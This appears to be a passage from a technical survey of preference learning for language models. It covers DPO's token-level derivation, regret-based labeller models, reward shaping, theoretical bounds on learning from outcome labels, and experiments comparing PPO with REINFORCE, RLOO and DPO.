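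Chang and colleagues prove that a version of DR-PO can come close to any target policy that the supervised fine-tuned model *covers*, meaning that no response is more than C times as likely under the target policy as under the fine-tuned model. The number of comparisons the proof requires grows with C, which can be very large for long texts. If the target policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, C is about 14,000. Resets make good states easy to reach only if the stored data contain them.

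A 2.8-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. The model's summaries won 70.2% of comparisons after DR-PO, 62.3% after PPO and 52.6% after DPO. DR-PO and PPO moved the policy about equally far from the reference policy, so DR-PO's gain over PPO did not come from a looser KL constraint. In separate experiments with one run per setting, the win rate rose from 60.7% when no episodes began with a reset to 68.5% when all did, though not steadily.

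The experiments do not isolate the effect of resetting, because the stored responses were summaries written by people. During reinforcement learning, DR-PO could start from the openings of good summaries, and PPO could not. In the theorem, the stored responses come from the fine-tuned model. An experiment that reset to that model's own text would show how much restoring a state helps by itself.

Resets have another use, which is to estimate the value of an unfinished response by sampling several endings and averaging their scores.

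### Only one path to each state

Appending also has the drawback that different sequences of choices never lead to the same state. A counter on a grid that moves one square right or one square up at each step can take more than a million routes in 20 moves, but it can end on only 21 squares. Whatever an agent learns about finishing from one of those squares is useful regardless of the route it took there. In text, the state is the whole sequence of tokens so far. With just two possible tokens, 20 choices lead to more than a million different states, and two responses that differ in one early token never reach the same state afterwards, even if every later token is the same.

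This matters most for critics that bootstrap. In control, such a critic can combine the start of one episode with the end of another when both pass through the same state. In text, it can share experience between episodes only by generalizing from one text to a similar one, which is harder because a single "not" can reverse the value of a sentence. Exact repeats are rare in robotics too, but a pole leaning at 3.0 degrees behaves almost exactly like one at 3.1 degrees.

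The full text also preserves differences that don't affect what follows. *RTPO* (2026), a training method for models that use tools, is based partly on this observation. If two histories have the same tool calls and results and differ only in the model's private reasoning, the value of continuing is the same, but the token-level view counts them as separate states.

Without resets, the prompt is the only state that many responses share. RLOO and GRPO compare responses that start from the same prompt. Researchers can create another shared starting point by resetting generation to any partial response.

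### Deriving DPO token by token

The original derivation of DPO treated a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same method with tokens as actions, and their derivation depends on the deterministic transitions.

Assume that every token has a reward r(s_t, y_t), unknown to the learner, and that people compare responses according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sums of these rewards. Training includes a KL penalty of strength β. Let V*(s) be the highest value obtainable from the text s, counting future rewards and future KL charges. Let Q*(s, y) be the value of adding token y and then continuing in the best way. Then

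Q*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1})

π*(y_t|s_t) = π_ref(y_t|s_t) × exp( [Q*(s_t, y_t) − V*(s_t)] / β )

The equation for Q* is the *soft Bellman equation*. (Rafailov and colleagues include the reference policy in Q*, but keeping it separate gives the same result.) The equation for π* shows how the best policy departs from the reference policy, in favour of tokens with high values. Its probabilities must sum to 1, which determines V*:

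V*(s) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y|s) exp( Q*(s, y) / β )

This is a "soft" maximum. It lies between the average value of the tokens under the reference policy and the value of the best token, because the KL term penalizes choosing the best token every time.

The rest of the derivation takes four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the equation for π* and insert the Bellman equation. This gives β log[ π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ] = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t).
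2. Solve for the reward: r(s_t, y_t) = β log[ π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ] + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}).
3. Add up the rewards of all the tokens. The value of each intermediate text appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes*. A finished text has no future value, which leaves total reward = V*(x) + β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].
4. Subtract the totals for two responses to the same prompt. V*(x) is the same in both, so it cancels.

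This leaves the DPO loss. A numerical check can use two-token responses again, with a reference policy that writes A or B with equal probability, β = 1, and a reward of 2 for AA and 0 for every other response. The value is 0.95 at the prompt, 1.43 after an A and 0 after a B. The best policy writes A first with probability 0.81 and then a second A with probability 0.88. For AA, the two log ratios are 0.48 and 0.57, and adding the prompt's value of 0.95 gives the reward of 2. For a response that begins with B, the log ratios sum to −0.95, and adding 0.95 gives the reward of 0.

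This derivation lets us interpret each token's log ratio as the token's advantage under the best policy, though it does not change how DPO trains. The first A has no reward of its own but has an advantage of 0.48, because it makes AA possible. This interpretation supports the token rewards in Reinforced Token Optimization, but it is exact only if training has found the best policy.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that different sets of token rewards always have different Q*, so the rewards and Q* determine each other. If two different sets of rewards had the same Q*, we could work backwards from the finished texts to the first token where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so the value of the text that follows is the same under both sets. Q* must therefore differ at that token, which contradicts the assumption. We can work backwards in this way because text never returns to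 an earlier state. They note that the proof fails in general MDPs. Earlier work on control obtained a similar correspondence by requiring a discount factor below 1.

Suppose a program searches for the next K tokens with the highest reward so far plus the value of the resulting text, with a bonus for text that is likely under the reference policy. Because of the telescoping sum, these are also the K tokens with the highest probability under the best policy, so a DPO model can guide the search without a critic. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. When the model summarized 256 Reddit posts, keeping five partial texts raised the win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they interpret as overoptimization.

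### What random transitions add

Now suppose that chance affects the next state, as it can when a user replies or a tool returns a result. When an agent chooses an action, its value depends on the average over possible next states:

Q*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + E[ V*(s_{t+1}) ]

The episode, however, continues from the state that actually occurred. The intermediate values no longer cancel exactly, and the total becomes

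total reward = V*(s₁) + Σ β log[ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + Σ ( V*(s_{t+1}) − E[ V*(s_{t+1}) ] )

The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse each new state was than expected. The value of the starting state still cancels between two episodes, but the luck doesn't, because each episode has its own. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which adapts DPO to models that run code while solving mathematics problems, has the same term. The term is zero when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise it is usually impossible to compute, because that requires knowing V* and the probability of every possible next state.

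Luck averages zero over many episodes, but it can still change what DPO learns. For example, suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The safe door always gives a reward of 1. The risky door gives 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller who compares the rewards almost always prefers the risky door when it gives 10, but prefers it 27% of the time when it gives nothing, so the risky door wins 42% of comparisons. With β = 1, DPO would multiply the odds of choosing the risky door by 0.7 relative to the reference policy, whereas the best policy would multiply them by 2.7. More comparisons would not fix this, because the error comes from leaving out the luck term.

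### Judging decisions instead of results

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a method for general MDPs, including stochastic ones. The method assumes that people judge clips by *regret* rather than total reward. Regret is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones, so less regret means a higher sum of advantages under the best policy.

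The next step uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. In this setting, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals α log π*(a|s), where α sets the strength of the variety bonus. Inserting this into the preference model gives

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / [ exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) ], where S = Σ γᵗ α log π*(a_t|s_t) over the clip

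Training fits the policy to people's choices, with no reward model, critic or reinforcement learning loop. The clips can start in different states, as they did in the first control experiments, because no state values have to cancel. Random transitions are not a problem either, because an advantage already averages over next states. In the example with the doors, a labeller who judges by regret prefers the risky door 73% of the time, whatever the outcome.

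Comparing whole responses to the same prompt by reward or by regret gives the same preferences. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the token advantages sum to the total reward minus V*(x), which cancels when the two responses are compared. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method, in which each clip is a single action from the same state. When transitions are random, the reward and regret comparisons differ by the luck term.

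The method removes the effect of luck by assuming that labellers disregard it. They must recognize a good decision that turned out badly and know how much the agent could have achieved from each state. Hejna and colleagues motivate the use of regret with a robot that earns a reward only at its goal. If the robot doesn't reach the goal in either of two clips, their total rewards are equal, but people would surely prefer the clip in which it moves towards the goal, and regret captures this preference. The proof that the method finds the best policy also requires unlimited comparisons and a known discount factor, which the researchers admit would be hard to communicate to labellers.

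With limited data, many policies fit equally well. Suppose an agent has three possible actions, and people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit these choices perfectly, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. To avoid solutions like the second, Hejna and colleagues give the rejected clip less weight in the loss, which favours policies that assign high probability to actions in the data.

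Contrastive Preference Learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks with 64-step clips. The baseline learned a reward model and then applied an established reinforcement learning algorithm to stored data. With 10,000 comparisons, Contrastive Preference Learning did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received exact measurements. When the policy received camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but Contrastive Preference Learning trained 1.6 times as fast and used less than a quarter of the parameters. A program had generated the comparisons from estimated regret, so they satisfied the method's main assumption by construction.

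Results with real human comparisons were mixed. The method outscored the baseline 109 to 89 on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, but scored 48 to the baseline's 72 on one for a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking comparisons did not follow regret, because a single person had made them according to fixed rules. If they are right, the method depends heavily on how people judge. Researchers continue to use the regret model in control, for example in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

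### The search that remains

In control, an agent explores to learn how the environment responds and which sequences of actions bring high rewards. An agent that already knows what every action does still has to explore for the second reason, just as a person who knows the rules of chess perfectly still has to find good moves.

Yang and colleagues still describe exploration as a central challenge for reasoning models. The chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 10 steps without error in 35% of attempts, but 50 steps in only 0.5%. Pretraining helps by making each step more likely to be right.

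In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's starting probabilities matter. Their experiments used automatic checkers rather than human preferences. The main task was to produce an exact target string, the film line about life being like a box of chocolates, which made it easy to measure how often a model succeeded before and after training. The *sparse* reward was zero unless the response contained the whole line, and any extra text lowered the reward.

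The *dense* reward gave partial credit according to edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the target. The table shows how often four unmodified models produced the line.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
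| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At 3.52%, a model produces the line about once in 28 attempts. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps and then learned quickly. At 0.48%, a model produces the line about once in 208 attempts. Clay and colleagues say that Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely" with the sparse reward. Its success rate rose twentyfold, but it fell far short of mastering the task.

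Because these models differ in size and training as well as in their starting probabilities, a cleaner test changes the probability within one model. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on a mixture of film lines that included the target, which raised the target's starting rate to 14%. Training with the sparse reward then raised it to 98.7%. They also trained each model to avoid the line until its rate was 0%, and none of these versions recovered with either reward.

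The outcome also depends on the task and on how many responses a training run samples, so there is no universal threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition mathematics problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate on the film line. The sparse reward raised this to only 10.2%. A dense reward, for which another language model checked five intermediate steps, raised it to 92.2%. Each percentage comes from 128 attempts at the same problem used in training, so the experiment shows that the model found a solution, not that it improved at mathematics in general.

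Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows at first. Their results support this for rare behaviour, but on the film line, none of the models that started at 0% learned the behaviour, even with partial credit.

Both dense rewards came after the complete response, so they are compatible with the contextual bandit description. They helped by distinguishing a near miss from a complete failure, without giving each token its own reward. A reward model in preference learning does this too, so preference learning should suffer less from this kind of exploration problem than training with a pass-or-fail checker. However, a learned score is inexact, unlike the edit distance, so this advantage depends on whether small differences in the score rank responses correctly.

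The prompts determine where the search takes place. Clay and colleagues showed this by training OLMo 3 with random rewards, which carry no useful signal. With 10,000 varied prompts, its scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics prompts, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while the other two scores fell by only two or three points. The model also saw each of the 100 prompts far more often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of subject matter from that of repetition.

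Resets can shorten the search if a correct prefix is already available. In the 50-step example, a model that starts from a correct prefix of 40 steps has a 35% chance of finishing correctly, compared with 0.5% when it starts from scratch.

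## Theory: what a comparison reveals about single steps

A reward for every step would make good behaviour faster to find, but people who compare two samples give one answer about all the steps together. How much we can learn about single steps from that answer depends on what they compare. In the first control experiments, the two clips generally started in different states from each other and ended in different states, usually with the episode still under way, whereas labellers of text usually see complete responses to the same prompt. With clips, it matters whether people judge only what the clip shows or also what would happen afterwards.

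### Two models of a labeller

The first control experiments assumed that only the rewards within a clip count. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of these rewards the *partial return*:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ( Σr over clip 1 − Σr over clip 2 )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, so this is the Bradley-Terry formula in a shorter form. Their alternative is the regret model, which Contrastive Preference Learning later adopted:

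regret = Σ [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ( regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1 )

V* is the best achievable return from a state and Q* the best achievable return after an action, in this case without a KL penalty or discounting. With deterministic transitions, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

regret = V*(start) − [ Σr + V*(end) ]

The partial return includes Σr but not the values of the start and end states. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Suppose that a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash has a reward of −10 and all other rewards are zero.

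| Clip | V*(start) | Σr | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the wall until a crash is certain | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that a rater will prefer the reckless clip with a probability of 73%, because that clip contains no scrape. The regret model predicts that the rater will almost always prefer the escape, which has the lower reward but ends in a safe state.

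Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who compared short drives in a delivery game. The participants had been taught the game's rewards as dollar amounts, so the researchers could calculate each model's predictions. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret describes people's choices better, but neither model predicts single choices well. Given enough comparisons, both models led to near-optimal driving, although regret did so more often with small datasets.

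### Where the two models agree on text

As the discussion of Contrastive Preference Learning showed, the two models give the same preferences for complete responses to one prompt, because the value of the prompt cancels and nothing follows the last token. For example, if the best possible score is 5 and two responses score 2 and 1, their regrets are 3 and 4, and both models give the better response a 73% chance of being preferred. This result requires a shared starting state, finished episodes and deterministic transitions. Standard preference data for text meet all three conditions, but clips of robots usually fail at least the first two.

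The models also give different predictions for unfinished text. In the earlier two-token example, only the response AA earns a reward of 1. If labellers compare a first token A with a first token B, neither has earned any reward yet, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives A a 73% chance, because starting with B makes the reward unreachable. In longer texts, however, the regret model may barely penalise a mistake, because an ideal writer could notice and correct it, leaving V* almost as high as after a good step. A labeller who marks the mistake down is probably thinking of how the actual writer would continue.

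A single turn is also only part of a conversation. Developers commonly train a model to maximize the score of its next reply, without counting later turns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that this amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns, which is short-sighted if the score is a reward. But if people judge by regret, the score estimates an advantage, which already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct.

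### Experiments with regret and with segments

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces RePO, a regret-based relative of DPO. Its definition of regret replaces Q* with the value of letting the model that generated the response continue. In training, each token's score is DPO's log ratio plus a second term, which compares the probabilities that the policy and the generating model assign to the remaining tokens. Under this definition, reward and regret differ even for complete responses. The definition is hard to justify in that case, because a labeller who can read the whole response has little reason to consider how the model might have continued.

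Kim and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 16,000 synthetic comparisons and used other language models as judges. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with DPO. But KTO, a method that learns from good-or-bad labels and has no regret term, reached 34.7%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO scored highest on a harder test, at 63.9% compared with 60.1% for RePO and 44.5% for DPO. Since KTO achieved most of the same gain, these results are weak evidence that labellers judge by regret.

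One of their tests did use unfinished text, on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 72.6% to 77.7% under DPO, but left it at about 80% under RePO. Kim and colleagues conclude that RePO already has a built-in preference for finished solutions. But in their main comparison, DPO scored 77.3% without any added pairs, and relative to that score the gain is only 0.4 percentage points. The test also does not show how people judge partial reasoning, because a fixed rule supplied the labels.

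Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, expect less of labellers. In their model, a person adds up the rewards in a clip and then guesses how much the policy on screen would earn afterwards. This requires no knowledge of the best policy. If the guess can be wrong by up to ν, the error in estimating a policy's value from clips of L steps is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

1/(1 − γ) × √( L log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) ν

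where N is the number of steps that labellers watch in total. Short clips reduce the first term because they give more comparisons for the same viewing time. Long clips reduce the second because they leave less to guesswork. With γ = 0.99, clips of 5 steps retain 96% of the guessing error and clips of 50 steps retain 61%. In experiments with a simulated running robot, the best clip length rose with N, as the formula predicts.

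On three simulated robots, when episodes were longest, SP3O with at least one of three clip lengths outperformed three methods that compare whole episodes. The labels were unrealistically good because a program generated them from the true reward, with access to how each episode had continued, and simulated 50 votes on every pair.

Assmus and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, to avoid toxic continuations. SP3O compared single sentences, while the competing methods compared complete continuations. With 64 tokens per continuation, SP3O did better than a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and about as well as P3O, the whole-response method that it extends. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it had with 64, while the other two slowed down. However, a classifier scored each sentence on its own, without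 estimating what would follow. Toxicity usually shows in a single sentence, but the value of a step in an argument often depends on later steps, so SP3O's advantage may not carry over to arguments.

### Dividing a reward among tokens

Suppose people compare complete responses, and their choices imply a total reward of 1 for the two-token response AA. A reward model could divide this total between the tokens as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). All three divisions predict the same choices between AA and any other complete response, so no number of these comparisons could show which is right. Comparisons of shorter clips could, because the divisions predict different choices there. If labellers followed the partial-return model and compared only the first A with a token worth 0, they would prefer the A with a probability of 73%, 50% or 62%, respectively.

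A reward model that had to give each token the same reward wherever it appeared could partly avoid this problem, because the same tokens recur in many responses. But real reward models take the whole text so far as input, so each text is a separate state, and the reward can be divided differently in each one.

When clips have equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step also leaves all preferences unchanged under the partial-return model, but it can reverse the goal. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, adding 2 points per step means it gains 1 point for every step it stays away. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why researchers often give all episodes the same length. With complete responses, such a constant would usually affect the preferences, because responses differ in length. An extra 0.01 per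 token would shift the difference in total reward between a 100-token and a 200-token response by 1 point.

The ambiguity about tokens does not affect which policy is best. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved a result on *potential-based shaping*, which Knox and colleagues apply to preference learning. Choose any function φ of the state, called a potential, and change the rewards to

r′(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + γφ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)

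The best policies stay the same. For text, we take γ = 1 and set the potential after the last token to 0. The intermediate potentials then cancel in the sum of the new rewards, so the total for every response to prompt x changes by the same amount, −φ(x). Setting φ = 1 after a first A and 0 everywhere else changes the per-token rewards from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

Shaping can still affect how quickly a policy learns. Under the new rewards, the return-to-go from token t is G_t − φ(s_t). If training uses full returns, the potential therefore acts as a baseline and affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. How the reward is divided among tokens matters more for a method that relies on a critic or looks only a few steps ahead, because it determines how soon a mistake shows up in the rewards.

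The ideal potential is V*. Each action's reward then equals its advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the two-token example, a first B would receive a reward of −1 immediately, so the learner wouldn't have to wait until the end to find out. Knox and colleagues argue that if people judge by regret, a reward model trained under the partial-return assumption learns an approximation of this advantage. They think this helps explain why the usual method works well even though it describes people poorly.

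The approximation can cause trouble in control tasks when its errors give a loop of actions a small positive total reward, because an agent can repeat the loop indefinitely. Text generation never returns to an earlier state, so it has no such loops. Small positive errors on many tokens could still favour long responses.

Some plausible step rewards are not a form of shaping. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that rewarding each step with its advantage under any policy gives the same best policy as the original reward, but that using Q-values, the expected returns after each action, may not. Suppose that, in two-token responses, one first token always leads to a score of 0.8. Another allows a perfect score of 1, but the current policy achieves it only 10% of the time and otherwise scores 0. Rewarding each token with its Q-value gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for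 the safe response and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the perfect one, because the sum counts the safe response's expected success twice. With advantages, the perfect response scores 0.2 higher, the same difference as under the original reward.

### Outcome labels and step labels

If a total hides its parts, labels for whole episodes might seem much harder to learn from than labels for single steps. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues shows that, under certain conditions, they are not. A learner receives n recorded episodes of H steps, each with only its total reward, and fits step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated return of any policy π is then at most a constant times

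H^(3/2) × √( C log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures coverage. C is the largest factor by which π takes any action in any state more often than the policy that generated the data. In the worst case, a learner with step labels also needs a number of episodes proportional to C. Learning without step labels therefore multiplies the required data by at most a fixed power of H.

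The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the states are Markov, meaning that the future depends only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the episodes come independently from one policy chosen in advance, so it does not cover learners that collect new data as they improve.

The last condition matters most. The fitted rewards could be too high before some state and too low after it, with the errors cancelling in the total. But if many episodes pass through that state, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. An ending that cancels the error in one beginning will not cancel a different error in another, so some totals will be wrong. The errors that can remain raise the reward of every beginning by about the same amount and lower that of every ending to match. This is approximately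 potential-based shaping, which is harmless.

The earlier example of a counter on a grid shows how much this helps. Suppose the data come from random moves, and π always follows one route of 20 moves that alternates between right and up. A random counter follows the whole route about once in a million attempts, but it makes the route's last move from the same square about once in 11 attempts, and each earlier move more often. In the theorem, C is therefore about 11 instead of about a million.

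In text, the last state contains the entire response, so only one path leads to it. C is therefore as large as the ratio for whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. That ratio was about 14,000 in the earlier example of 100 tokens. The theorem still applies, but it no longer gives an exponential saving. Step labels have the same coverage problem in this analysis, so the theorem does not show that they would be much better for text. It also does not contradict the search result by Zhong and colleagues, in which token rewards save an enormous number of attempts, because their learner chooses which texts to try, whereas the data in this theorem are fixed in advance.

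A version of the theorem for pairwise preferences replaces the totals with Bradley-Terry comparisons and multiplies the error bound by V e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total rewards. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and about 110,000 for V = 5. Comparisons give little information about the size of large reward gaps. In the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 points and 99.8% when it is 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many comparisons. Both theorems give upper limits on the error, so learning may be much easier in practice.

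### Whether one reward lies behind the labels

These results assume that people's choices reflect a single reward, with some noise. In control tasks, researchers could compare the labels with a hidden game score and see when departing from that score was useful, as in Enduro. For most text, the nearest substitute is agreement between raters. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, agreement was about 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group.

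An agreement rate of 73% has at least two explanations. Everyone may share one reward but choose with some randomness, picking the better response 84% of the time. Two such people agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of cases. Or 84% of people may always prefer one response and 16% always prefer the other, which also gives 73%. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two explanations, because they would agree with themselves 73% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

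If people firmly disagree, there may be no single reward that fits their combined choices. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score, which misses the two-to-one majority on every pair.

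Labels also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept the reward in a driving game fixed and tried to change how people turned it into preferences. Choices moved close to the intended preference model when people saw each clip's regret or partial return, or had practised judging by one of these measures. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. When participants had to apply their training to a new game, it failed for one of the two models, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

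These experiments concern sequences of actions, and the two models coincide for complete responses to one prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite recent studies of annotation in general. In some, annotators overrode their own judgement when they believed a system would learn from their answers. Another found that annotators have considerable freedom to interpret principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often interpret them differently from one another.

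Adding more raters reduces random noise but not a shared or lasting bias. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse M sources that each label the same K comparisons. Each source's choice probabilities may differ from an ideal labeller's by a total of up to ω over the K comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest total loss of reward that any algorithm can guarantee during training is √(K/M) + ω. With 10,000 comparisons and four sources, the first term is 50. If every source is off by one percentage point on each comparison, ω is 100, and adding sources reduces only the first term. An algorithm that pools the labels as if they were unbiased can lose as much as ω√K, here 10,000, or one point of reward per comparison.

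Shi and colleagues treat all disagreement as error relative to one ideal labeller. In a game with a known score, a program can serve as that labeller, as it did in the control experiments with artificial comparisons. For most requests to a chatbot, researchers cannot measure ω because they have no ideal labeller to compare the raters with.

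## Experiments that remove parts of the control-task algorithm

Once a reward model is trained, an algorithm has to train the language model to score higher on it. For a long time, the usual choice was PPO, which has two safeguards carried over from control tasks: a critic that reduces noise in the gradient and a clip that limits how far an update moves the policy. Researchers have removed each one to test what it contributes to training on text.

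### Why control needed a clip and a critic

In control tasks, a policy starts from random weights and collects its own training data. Its returns are noisy because they depend on random starting positions and on hundreds of later actions, many of them exploratory. Bad updates are also hard to undo. If an update makes a robot fall over immediately, the next batch of data will contain few examples of walking for the policy to learn from.

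The clip addresses bad updates. Collecting experience is slow, so engineers want several updates from each batch, but Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with an ordinary policy gradient often causes "destructively large policy updates". PPO instead maximizes

E[ min( ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

Here ρ_t is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Â_t is the estimated advantage, and *clip* moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +2, the objective rises from 2 to 2.4 as the ratio grows from 1 to 1.2, then stays flat, which removes the incentive to raise the probability further. With an advantage of −2, the objective stops improving once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. But if the ratio has risen to 1.5, the objective equals the unclipped value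 of −3, and the gradient still lowers the action's probability.

On the seven robot tasks, PPO averaged −0.39 with no limit on policy updates. It scored between 0.70 and 0.82 with clipping, depending on ε, and between 0.62 and 0.74 with a KL penalty on each update, so having some limit mattered more than its exact form. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 study which found that PPO's implementation details matter more than clipping, so even in control tasks, clipping may contribute less than these scores suggest.

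The critic addresses noise, through generalized advantage estimation, a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Each δ_t measures how much better one step turned out than the critic V predicted. With λ = 0, only the first δ counts. With λ = 1, the critic's intermediate values cancel, which leaves the full return minus V(s_t).

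The same λ has a very different effect when the only reward comes at the end. With γ = 1, a score R that arrives after n more tokens, and no KL charges, the formula becomes

Â_t = λⁿR + (1 − λ)[ V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(s_{t+n}) ] − V(s_t)

With λ = 0.95, the actual score has a weight of 36% in the estimate at 20 tokens before the end and 0.6% at 100 tokens before the end. The rest comes from the critic's predictions. In CartPole, the rewards of the next few steps have nearly full weight, so the critic has less influence.

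### Training without them

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that preference learning on text needs neither safeguard. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The reward models were trained on about 93,000 preference comparisons for the summaries and 112,000 for the dialogues.

They first varied λ in PPO, using Llama-7B on the dialogues. Lowering λ reduces noise but adds bias. The reward was highest with λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so the added bias outweighed the benefit of less noise.

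Next they turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic, which made no meaningful difference to learning. Clipping had been active less than 5% of the time on average for every dataset and model. They then set λ = 1 and also removed the probability ratio, which reduces PPO to what they call the vanilla policy gradient. This method still treats each token as an action and trains a value network, but uses that network only as a baseline. Performance stayed the same or improved slightly.

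Finally, they tested whether an algorithm needs to model partial responses. The vanilla policy gradient credits each token with the rewards from that token onward and subtracts a learned baseline for the text so far. Their version of REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a moving average of past rewards. RLOO also treats the response as one action, but compares two or four responses to the same prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference response on 1,000 test prompts. For the dialogues, the reference was the response people preferred in the original data.

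| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that REINFORCE beats PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, but this range is for the vanilla policy gradient, which leads PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points in the table. The version that treats the response as one action leads by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points, and RLOO with four responses leads by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1.

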